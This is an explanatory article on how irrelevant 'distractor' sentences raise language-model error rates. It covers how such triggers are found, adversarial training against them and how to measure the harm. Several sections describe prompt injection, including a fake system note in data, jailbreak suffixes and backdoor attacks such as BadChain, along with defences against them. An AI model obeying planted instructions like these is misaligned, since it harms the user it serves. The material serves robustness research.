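# Adversarial training against distractor triggers in language models: how it works and where it fails

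## What is a distractor trigger, and what does it mean to train against one?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by finding inputs on which it fails and training it on those inputs with the correct answers. Computer-vision researchers developed it for image classifiers, which can misread a picture after a change too small for a person to see. Language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, have a similar weakness. A model that solves a maths problem can get it wrong when an irrelevant sentence is added.

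Here is a short problem, adapted from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*:

> Elsa has 5 apples, and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many apples do the two of them have in total?

Anna has 7 apples, so the answer is 12. Now the same problem with one more sentence:

> Elsa has 5 apples, and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. *Liz has 4 peaches.* How many apples do the two of them have in total?

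The answer is still 12. The sentence about Liz is a **distractor**: text added to a problem that does not change the correct answer. A model might add the 4 and answer 16, and Shi and colleagues found that models often use the irrelevant number in their calculations. A distractor can also cause an error when the model doesn't use its number. In another of their problems, a woman buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, which comes to $48 a year. Given an extra sentence about how often her neighbour buys shampoo, a model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96.

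A **distractor trigger** is a short piece of irrelevant text that raises the error rate on many different problems when added to them unchanged. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports several, including the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Unlike a distractor about peaches, which belongs in a problem about fruit, this remark can be added to a problem about apples or a question about coin flips.

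Whether a phrase counts as a trigger depends on the model. Rajeev and colleagues tested three phrases on DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers), and on a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. One phrase multiplied the smaller model's error rate by 1.24 but did not change R1's. Irrelevance is also a matter of degree. Another of their phrases is a question about whether the answer might be around 175. It qualifies as a distractor because it doesn't change the correct answer, but a student would reasonably take it for a hint.

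### Backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Security researchers study several other kinds of text that make a model misbehave, and they use the word "trigger" for some of them.

A distractor trigger works on the model as its developer shipped it, whereas a *backdoor trigger* works only if someone has tampered with the model first. In the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency (NIST, 2025), the attacker slips examples into the training data that teach the model to behave differently whenever a certain word or phrase appears.

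A *jailbreak suffix* is a string that a user adds to a request to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. With a distractor, the question is harmless, and the model fails by answering it incorrectly.

*Prompt injection* puts an instruction where the model will read it. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from jailbreaking by who is malicious. In a jailbreak it is the user, while in an injection it is someone else, who has planted text in an email, document or website that the model processes for an innocent user. In one of the paper's training examples, the user wants a program that finds prime numbers, and the accompanying data includes a fake system note containing an instruction to produce an anagram of "fire". The attack succeeds if the model carries out this extra task, whereas the remark about cats contains no task.

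These categories overlap. A backdoor phrase can serve as a jailbreak that works on any request, as NIST points out. *BadChain* (2024) describes an attack that looks exactly like a distractor trigger, in which an emoticon at the end of a maths question makes the model multiply the correct answer by 2.1. It works only because the attacker has also put doctored worked examples into the prompt, so it is a backdoor, though nobody touched the training data. In *OverThink* (2025), the attacker hides a decoy problem in retrieved text so that a reasoning model wastes computation on it, which puts the attack somewhere between a distractor and an injection. Chen and colleagues discuss an injection in which the planted text asks for a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis. The user gets a wrong answer to their own question, as with a distractor, but because the model followed an instruction. Rajeev and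 colleagues found their distractor phrases with a modified version of PAIR, a program for finding jailbreaks, and they call a wrong answer a jailbreak.

For anyone designing a defence, the difference between distractors and prompt injection probably matters most. Chen and colleagues put untrusted text in a separate message type and train the model never to obey instructions found there. Distractors allow no equivalent rule, because the detail about Liz's peaches is in the user's question, among sentences the model needs, and the model has to work out which sentences bear on the answer.

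### From nonsense strings to ordinary sentences

The idea of one string that works on every input comes from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Their search starts by putting a dummy trigger, such as "the the the", in front of each review in a batch of positive film reviews. It then computes the gradient, which is how the model's loss for the label "negative" would change with small changes to the vectors that represent the trigger words. For each position, it uses the gradient to search the whole vocabulary for the words that should lower this loss most, keeps the best few candidates, and repeats. For one sentiment classifier, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them.

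An attacker needs access to a model's internals to search for a trigger, but not to use one. Wallace and colleagues stressed that an attacker can give a finished trigger to anyone, and that triggers often work on models that weren't used in the search. They also searched for single-word triggers against two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, those words reduced the accuracy of a third model, not used in the search, more than that of either of the two.

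Some of these early triggers would not meet the definition of a distractor. The single word "nobody" made a model classify 99.43% of sentences that followed from their premise as contradicting it, but adding "nobody" to the start of a statement arguably changes its meaning. The same problem may affect triggers designed to read more naturally. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, noted that simple checks can catch gibberish, so they restricted the search to common grammatical patterns and penalised word sequences that the language model GPT-2 found improbable. One result was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Such triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%, but a review that opens with those words is no longer plainly positive.

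Whole-sentence distractors come from a separate, slightly older line of research. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trace it to Jia and Liang (2017), who added related but useless sentences to reading-comprehension passages and saw accuracy drop sharply. The phrases of Rajeev and colleagues combine the two lines of research. They are ordinary English, they apply to any problem, and the search for them uses no gradients. One language model proposes additions to a problem, a second tries to solve it, and a third checks the result.

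### SFT, DPO and RLVR

To train a model against distractors, a developer needs problems that contain them and a signal that favours good responses over bad ones. Three methods supply this signal.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model further on good responses that already exist. It pairs the problem that includes Liz's peaches with a worked solution that reaches 12, and raises the probability of each successive word of that solution. The model learns by imitation, so the result depends on the solutions in the training set.

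**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs. For an input $x$ there is a preferred response $y_w$, for instance a solution that reaches 12, and a rejected one $y_l$, for instance a solution that adds the peaches. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

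where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, faster than the rejected one does.

The frozen copy also stops the model from drifting too far, but Chen and colleagues argue that for prompt injection it holds the model to the wrong behavior, because the frozen copy falls for the attack when given an attacked input. They therefore give the frozen copy the clean input and the model in training the attacked one. On the same data, ordinary DPO pushed the log-probability of the bad responses down to about −400, and the altered version pushed it to about −700. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous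 Attacks*, also kept the attack away from the frozen copy when they trained against jailbreaks, because training was unstable otherwise. The argument seems to apply equally well to distractors, though neither group tested it on them.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** needs no worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues use a variant that scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 6 of 8 attempts at Elsa's problem reach the correct answer, 12. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. Training then makes the reasoning in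 the correct attempts more probable and the reasoning in the wrong ones less probable.

Distractors suit this method because a distractor, by definition, leaves the answer key valid. But a distractor is useful for RLVR only while it makes some, but not all, of the eight attempts fail. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Training as a min-max problem

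The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it for images. For distractors it becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d \in D} L(\theta,\, x \oplus d,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ its correct answer, $D$ the set of allowed distractors, and $x \oplus d$ the problem with distractor $d$ added. The loss $L$ grows as the model with weights $\theta$ does worse; for RLVR one can think of it as the share of failed attempts. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the distractor that does the most harm on each problem. The trainer solves the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. If the worst-case loss on a problem is close to zero, no allowed distractor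 can do much harm there.

The promise depends on how well the search finds the maximum. For images, that search turned out to be manageable. Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by no more than a small amount. For each of several images, they started from 100,000 random points within that limit and increased the loss in small steps. The searches ended at many different local maxima, but for any one image the loss at those maxima was nearly equal. So a single good search finds a change about as harmful as any that gradient methods can find, and a network trained against such searches also resisted a wide range of other attacks.

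Words can't be changed gradually as pixel values can. There is no half-step between "cats" and "dogs", so a search has to jump from one word to another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a distractor of ten tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible forms. Xhonneux and colleagues call this a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions. It is also harder to check whether a distractor is allowed. A program can quickly verify that no pixel has changed too much, but whether a sentence leaves the correct answer unchanged depends on its meaning, and Shi and colleagues checked their sentences by hand.

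Trainers make do with stand-ins for the true maximum:

- *Word-by-word gradient search*, a descendant of the method of Wallace and colleagues. The best-known version needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to compute one attack, according to Xhonneux and colleagues.
- *Attacks on the embeddings*, the vectors into which a model converts its input. These vectors do allow small steps. Xhonneux and colleagues trained this way with about 1/299 of the computation, and their models became more resistant to jailbreaks written in real words. But a nudged vector spells no sentence, and Chen and colleagues tried the approach against prompt injection and did not find it effective.
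- *Search by a language model.* For every training example, Chen and colleagues had a model propose 8 injections, kept the most damaging, and repeated this 30 times. The training used the best of 240 tries.

Each of these searches finds a bad case, but none can show that it is the worst. The true maximum may be well above what the search found, in which case the formula's guarantee no longer holds. A failed search also doesn't prove that a model is safe. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) proposes testing the searches directly by first establishing through brute force that a damaging input exists, then running the search over the same space. If the search finds nothing, it has missed an input that is known to exist.

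A rough maximum can still be useful. After the 240-try training with the altered DPO loss, three search methods not used in training succeeded in 7% to 12% of their attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model. An earlier defence, trained on simple injections found without search, let through 85% to 95%. These results are for injections, though, and are not guaranteed to hold for distractors.

The approximation that takes the least compute replaces $D$ with a list. In **fixed-distractor training**, someone writes or collects the distractors before training starts, and the list stays the same however well the model learns to handle it. **Evolving-distractor training** generates new distractors against the current model as it learns, which is closer to the formula but takes more compute. Xhonneux and colleagues would call the fixed kind data augmentation rather than adversarial training, but the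 broader usage of "adversarial training" covers both.

### What to measure

Evaluating a defence requires three measurements. **Clean accuracy** is the share of problems that the model solves with no distractor present. **Accuracy under distractors** is the share of the same problems that it solves with a distractor present. This is measured once with **seen triggers**, of a kind that was in the training data, and once with **unseen triggers**, of a kind that was not. A result on unseen triggers is hard to interpret without knowing what is new, which may be only the wording, the position in the problem, the type of distractor, its difficulty, or the subject of the problems.

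**Degradation** is the gap, in percentage points, between clean accuracy and accuracy under distractors. It is misleading on its own. If training takes a model from 90% clean and 75% under distractors to 60% on both, degradation falls from 15 points to zero even though accuracy has dropped in both conditions.

Arockiaraj and colleagues' film-review experiment shows why the first two numbers should be read together. They retrained their classifier over 100 rounds against newly generated triggers. With the original reviews kept in the training mix, accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 33%, while clean accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. With only the triggered reviews, accuracy under attack reached 49% and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 84%. But the triggers for training and testing came from the same search method, so the experiment doesn't provide the third number, which can matter most. The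 injection defence mentioned earlier let through only 1.8% of a standard set of attacks, but the figures of 85% to 95% for the same model came from *adaptive attacks*, in which the attacker searched anew against the defended model.

With more than one trigger, "accuracy under distractors" is ambiguous. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems without a trigger. Of those 90, it fails 8 with trigger A, 4 with trigger B and 12 with trigger C. The failures for A and C have two problems in common, and there is no other overlap. The model still misses the other 10 problems with every trigger.

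| Measure | Problems solved out of 100 | Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 90 | – |
| Trigger A | 82 | 8 |
| Trigger B | 86 | 4 |
| Trigger C | 78 | 12 |
| Average over the three | 82 | 8 |
| Worst single trigger | 78 | 12 |
| Any trigger allowed on each problem | 68 | 22 |

In the last row, a problem counts as solved only if the model solves it under all three triggers, A, B and C. The triggers break 8 + 4 + 12 − 2 = 22 different problems, which leaves 68. This figure can never exceed the score under the worst single trigger, which can never exceed the average.

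Which of them to report depends on the threat. If irrelevant text gets into problems by accident, the average is a fair summary. An attacker who publishes one phrase for others to paste everywhere will choose trigger C. An attacker who can try several phrases on the same problem gets the result in the last row. The min-max formula describes this last attacker, because its maximum is inside the average, so the worst distractor can differ from problem to problem. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) makes the same distinction for image attacks: averaging shows most clearly how resistance to one type of attack trades off against resistance to another, while the worst choice for each input is the more natural measure for security.

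The any-trigger figure can also make harmless phrases look harmful, because most models pick their words partly at random and sometimes fail a problem they usually solve. A model that solves every problem 90% of the time, with or without an added phrase, will get all three attempts right under three harmless phrases only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. The phrases then appear to have lowered accuracy by 17 points. A fair comparison also gives the model three attempts at the clean problem and requires all three to be right.

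Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model always choose its most probable next word, and they still found a large gap between the measures. An OpenAI model that solved 95 of 100 clean problems was right on 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence, but it solved every tested version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Each problem had about 40 versions, so this test is much harder to pass than one with three triggers.

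## How much do irrelevant phrases hurt, and how is the harm measured?

How much an irrelevant phrase hurts depends on the model, the phrase and how researchers count errors. One added statement per problem cut a small model's accuracy on school maths by more than 60 percentage points in a 2024 test, while thousands of nonsense words changed a leading model's average accuracy by less than one point in a 2026 test. The best-known claim, that phrases like the one about cats raise errors by 300%, is based on a three-percentage-point rise in the error rate, and chance may explain much of that rise.

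### School maths with one extra sentence

Shi and colleagues built their test set, GSM-IC, from GSM8K, a standard collection of more than 8,000 school word problems. They picked 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They then wrote template sentences with blanks for a person and a number, such as one giving someone's shoe size. Filling in the blanks produced 58,052 problems, and they tested models on a random 4,000.

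Because the distractors were built from templates, their effects can be compared by type. The OpenAI model that solved 95% of the clean problems solved 80.7% when the extra sentence was about an unrelated topic, but only 63.1% when it was on the topic of the problem. Accuracy was 68.3% when the sentence was about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and 76.6% when it was about a stranger. The size of the number in the distractor mattered less, with accuracy at 70.2% when it was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem and 74.6% when it was not.

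The drop from 95% probably overstates the effect somewhat. The same model scored only about 60% on a wider sample of GSM8K. Shi and colleagues kept problems that some method had already solved, and those must include a few that the model only narrowly solved. Even a harmless rewording would make the model get some of these wrong, and GSM-IC includes no harmless rewording for comparison. The 17.6-point gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences doesn't have this weakness, because both kinds of sentence were added to problems from the same selected set.

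Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy under distractors from 72.4% to 77.8%. The number of problems it solved in every tested version rose from 6 to 15 out of 100. A worked example containing a distractor helped about as much (76.8%), and neither change noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary problems. Shi and colleagues also let the model try each problem 20 times, and at least one attempt was right on 99.7% of the problems. So the extra sentence made errors more likely but rarely left the model unable to solve the problem.

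Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested models with irrelevant statements that look as if they belong in the calculation. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers and drew 50 versions of each. They then added an irrelevant statement to create a variant called GSM-NoOp. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

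| Model | Accuracy without the statement (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

Of these six models, only o1-preview lost less than the 22.6 points that the older OpenAI model lost on GSM-IC. Some of the "errors" are debatable, though, because the problems are ambiguous in a way that the kiwi problem is not. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The intended answer ignores the donation, but the donation is part of the question itself, and a careful student might well take it for a condition.

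Other researchers have disputed the statistics behind a different result in *GSM-Symbolic*, the smaller drop that occurs when only names and numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this drop isn't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The GSM-NoOp drops are large enough to avoid this problem. Even if one counts only the 100 templates as independent problems, o1-preview's drop of 15.3 points is about three standard errors.

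### Results from 2026

Later test sets, including the benchmark in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), control the distractors more tightly. Others use harder tasks and longer distractors.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added one of three kinds of text to benchmark questions: a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. One of their eleven datasets is AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems for US high-school students. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on it fell from 87.7% to between 81% and 83% with each kind of text. DeepSeek's R1 (May 2025 version) lost 6 to 7 points with random text and 35 with the look-alike passages, falling from 76.0% to 41.4%. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b lost only 3 points with the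 look-alikes, less than it lost with random text. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

Lee and colleagues' headline result is a drop in scores of up to 80%, which comes from an 8-billion-parameter model. They combine scores from eleven datasets with a harmonic mean, an unusual choice because a single very low score can sharply lower the result. The model scored 0.8% on one tool-use task with look-alike passages, which pulled its overall mean down to 6.3%. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5% to 26.8%, still a loss of nearly half.

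Distractors written for the problem also remain effective against small reasoning models. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant details to Bengali word problems, which lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 14.2 to 19.9 points. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model without reasoning training, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. As in GSM-IC, the most harmful details were close to the subject of the problem. Quantities belonging to related people or things caused error rates of 46% to 94%, depending on the model.

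The most recent results on leading models come from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), which tested eight models on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with about 10,000 tokens of invented words before each question. Average accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, moving by at most 0.9 and 2.1 points respectively on any benchmark.

Underneath the averages, many individual answers changed. For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the model's chance of answering correctly, averaged over ten different stretches of nonsense. *Instability* is the average of $|\Delta_i|$, which counts gains and losses alike. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss over the tenth of questions that lose most. Both measures come out above zero even if the nonsense has no effect, because 20 attempts per question give only a rough estimate of the model's chances.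 Zhang, Koyejo and Yang therefore drew repeated samples from the clean attempts alone, found how large each measure would be by chance, and subtracted that. Here are their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Loss on the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
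| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The models ran with reasoning switched off where possible, and allowing some reasoning reduced the instability considerably. The nonsense also contained no numbers that a model might mistakenly use in its answer. The result is therefore close to a lower bound on the effect of irrelevant text in mid-2026, and stronger models have come out since. None of these tests used GSM-NoOp's kind of statement on a model of GPT-5.5's generation. I'd guess the average effect would be small there too, given how much o1-preview had already improved on GPT-4o, but I'm extrapolating from two 2024 models.

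### How CatAttack found its phrases

Rajeev and colleagues found their phrases with CatAttack, a search that uses three models. The *attacker*, GPT-4o, proposes additions and checks that they don't change the problem itself. DeepSeek V3 then attempts the altered problem as a *proxy* for the real target, R1, which is slow and expensive to attack directly because it writes thousands of words of reasoning per answer. If the third model, the *judge*, marks the proxy's answer correct, the attacker receives the failed attempt and tries again, up to 20 times.

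Without any attack, V3 got 382 of 2,000 problems wrong, which left 1,618 to attack. The attacker made V3 fail on 574 of these (35%), and R1 also got 114 of the 574 altered problems wrong (20%).

People then checked the 114 apparent successes against R1. About 60% of the altered problems still had the same meaning as the original. The checkers solved those problems themselves and found that R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of them. That leaves roughly 55 real successes out of 1,618 problems, or 3.4%. The 574 were not filtered this way, so the 35% must include altered problems whose meaning had changed.

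The 35% has another weakness. Twenty attempts give the proxy twenty chances to slip. Suppose V3 fails a problem that it usually solves 2% of the time, whatever the attacker adds. After 20 attempts it will have failed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

Real errors cluster on a few hard problems, which would make the true share smaller. But the 35% has no matching figure for 20 attempts at the unchanged problem, so it is impossible to tell how much of it the attacker caused.

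Rajeev and colleagues picked three problem-independent additions from the successes: advice to always save at least 20% of one's earnings for future investments, the remark about cats, and the question about 175. This selection doesn't bias the next test, because that test used a fresh sample of 225 problems from nine sources.

### The 300% figure

Rajeev and colleagues report in their abstract that the likelihood of a wrong answer rises by more than 300%. In their results, however, R1's error rate triples from 1.5% to 4.5%, an increase of 200%. On 225 problems, that is about 10 wrong answers instead of about 3.

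The two rates may not be comparable. The 4.5% is the share of problems that R1 fails with at least one of three triggers, so R1 has three chances to fail on each problem. The paper describes the 1.5% as R1's rate of random failure "over 10 runs per query", which can be read in two ways.

It could be the share of wrong answers among all the clean runs. In that case it gives R1 one chance to fail, and the fair comparison is with three clean attempts. If failures strike independently, the chance of at least one in three attempts is

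$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%,$$

which is almost exactly the 4.5% observed with the phrases. The smaller model trained on R1's outputs shows the same pattern. Its baseline works out at 2.8%, three clean attempts would give 8.2%, and the observed figure was 8.0%.

The clean error rate could instead be the share of problems that R1 missed at least once in ten clean runs. In that case, R1 had more chances to fail without the trigger than with it, and the real effect is larger than threefold.

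The first reading seems more likely, since the paper describes averaging over runs. On that reading, 4.4% is an upper limit on what chance alone would produce, because failures are not independent. On R1, the three phrases individually multiplied the error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If they had caused failures on different problems, the combined error rate would have been about 7%. It was 4.5%, so the phrases often caused failures on the same problems, and failures in repeated attempts without the phrases would presumably overlap too.

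The single-phrase figures are better evidence because each phrase gets one chance, as the baseline does under this reading. They average 1.6 times the baseline for R1 and 1.5 times for the smaller model, or rises of about 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points. These are my estimates from the published multiples, and they suggest a small effect that may be real.

According to the abstract, the remark about cats that gave the attack its name more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the results it is the phrase that left R1's error rate unchanged.

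Mistakes in the marking also matter when the whole baseline is three problems, and one of the paper's illustrations seems to contain one. In that problem, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. The paper shows the model's answer for Bob changing from 171.43 to 160 after the question about 175, as an example of a successful attack. But 160 is correct, because Jim then weighs 40 pounds and 160 − 120 = 40, a quarter of 160.

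Rajeev and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025 and tested more models. *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary by the software company Weights & Biases, describes a test on 1,000 GSM8K problems in which some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. It also describes trials of several defences. Larger samples make the estimates more reliable, but a percentage increase can look dramatic when a model makes few errors to begin with. For example, a model whose error rate rises from 0.5% to 4% has a 700% increase in errors and a 3.5 percentage point drop in accuracy.

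The phrases also made answers longer. These are the shares of responses that exceeded a given multiple of the model's original length:

| Model | More than 1.5 times | More than 2 times | More than 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Longer answers may be the more serious harm for someone who pays by the word. The table also has no control showing how much length varies without the irrelevant phrase. A reasoning model's answers to the same question can differ greatly in length, and the paper doesn't report how often a second answer to the clean prompt is twice as long as the first.

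### How many problems does a test need?

Suppose a developer trains a model against these phrases and wants to know whether the training worked. Let $p_1$ be the error rate under distractors before the training and $p_2$ the rate after it. If each condition uses its own sample of problems, the number needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

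The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the required sample size.

| What the defence achieves | Error rate before and after | Problems per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the combined effect on R1 | 4.5% → 1.5% | 500 |
| Removes half of it | 4.5% → 3.0% | 2,500 |
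| Removes the effect of the strongest single phrase on R1 | 3.0% → 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Removes half of that | 3.0% → 2.25% | 7,100 |
| Removes half of GPT-4o's drop on GSM-NoOp | 36.9% → 21.0% | 120 |

With one run on each of 225 problems, even the full 3-point difference between 4.5% and 1.5% has a margin of error of 3.1 points, so this test can't reliably distinguish a perfect defence from a useless one.

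Testing both models on the same problems reduces the number needed, because only the problems whose outcome changes then carry information. About 250 problems are enough if the defence fixes 3% of them and breaks none, but the number rises to 430 if it fixes 4% and breaks 1%. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found flips in both directions, which suggests that real comparisons will look more like the second case. Running each problem ten times also helps, but ten runs on 225 problems give less information than single runs on 2,250 different problems, because the same hard problems keep failing.

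Testing the defence only on problems the model previously got wrong with the distractor saves effort but can overstate the defence's benefit. If the model gets a problem wrong half the time, it will get it right on half of retests even without the defence. A fair comparison therefore retests the undefended model on the selected problems and uses its second score as the baseline.

The easiest remedy is to use distractors that do more harm. About a hundred problems can be enough to detect a defence that closes half the gap on GSM-NoOp, whereas several thousand may not be enough with the three CatAttack phrases on a strong model.

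### Do triggers carry over from one model to another?

A trigger can be called universal because it works on many inputs or because it works on many models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested whether jailbreak suffixes that an automatic search had optimised on one model also worked on others. Among 13 open models, a suffix found on one often failed on others. Models trained to refuse through preference optimisation methods, such as DPO, were extremely hard to jailbreak even when the search ran directly against them. Models trained on examples of good responses were highly susceptible, and suffixes found on them mostly worked on new kinds of harmful request too.

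CatAttack seems to be a contrast, since its phrases came from V3 but also affected R1 and its offshoot, and changed the response length of two OpenAI models. A plausible reason is that a search over tokens fits its string to one model's weights, whereas an English sentence can only work through tendencies that many models share. Wallace and colleagues also found that optimised strings transferred well, but they tested small text classifiers.

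The contrast is weaker than it looks. Only 20% of the successful attacks on V3 also worked on R1, and some of those had changed the problem's meaning. The cat phrase didn't transfer to R1 at all. V3 and R1 come from the same line of models, and the third model learned from R1's outputs, so the March version's error rates are little evidence of transfer to unrelated models.

The results of Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also suggest that models don't share the same weak spots, at least for meaningless text. They compared which questions each model gained or lost when they added the nonsense. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between models was 0.00. The 10% of questions that suffered most in one model overlapped with the worst 10% in another barely more than expected by chance. Testing a defence only on one model's weak spots would therefore miss most of another model's.

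### Why would an irrelevant sentence matter at all?

Mirzadeh and colleagues think that models learned from problems in which every fact was needed. School problems rarely include an irrelevant number, so a model can do well by turning each statement into an operation. That fits the subtracted kiwis and their observation that models tend to multiply when a problem mentions a discount, whatever the context. On-topic sentences look most like the facts a school problem would supply, which explains why they do the most harm in GSM-IC and *DAGGER*.

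If this were the whole explanation, showing a model a few problems with useless facts should help. Shi and colleagues found that this improved results by about four points, but when Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight worked examples that each contained a useless statement, Llama 3 8B did no better on GSM-NoOp and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Perhaps eight examples can't undo a habit learned from millions of training problems. Neither group checked how rare useless facts are in the training data, so their rarity remains an assumption, though a reasonable one.

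The question about 175 may do harm through anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on an estimate. In one example from Rajeev and colleagues, R1 had to find the length of a triangle's side, which is 61, and solved the clean problem in 2,346 tokens. With the question about 175 added, it used 16,420 tokens, made a mistake, ran into contradictions, and finally answered 175 on the grounds that the problem suggested it. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because it is a single case and R1 turned to the suggestion only after its own calculation had failed. If anchoring were common, wrong answers would cluster around 175 and would move if the phrase named another number. The paper reports neither test. Of the three phrases, this one harmed R1 most, while the advice about saving did more damage to the smaller model.

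That advice may mislead the model in a different way, by looking like an instruction. In one of the paper's examples, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers her money in ten months, so her monthly revenue is $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. When the advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings was added, the model answered $4,625. The paper doesn't explain this number, but it is the revenue Kim would need to save 20% of her monthly profit and still recover her money in ten months: $3,125 less a fifth is $2,500, and $3,125 + $1,500 = $4,625. The model seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem.

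The same advice also caused an error unrelated to saving. In a calculus problem about where a function stops rising or falling steadily, R1 dropped the requirement that an interval lie within the function's domain, and its response doubled in length. The error in the coin problem was also unrelated to the added remark about cats. The right answer is 56/1024, or 7/128, but the model gave 7/32, or 56/256, apparently because it counted eight coin flips instead of ten.

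Slips like these suggest that some distractors disturb the calculation, whatever their content. Invented words contain no fact, hint or instruction, yet Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that as few as ten tokens of them changed some answers. Among the MMLU-Pro questions on which GPT-5.4 did much worse, new calculation errors were the most common fault, at 62%. Results tended to change more on questions where a model was already unsure, but the correlation was modest (0.21) and didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. Copying words from the context, which earlier research had blamed, can't be the full explanation, because invented words share little with the question or its answer. Lee and colleagues found that models give disproportionate attention to distractor tokens, especially when they answer wrongly, but that attention could as easily be a symptom of the confusion as its cause.

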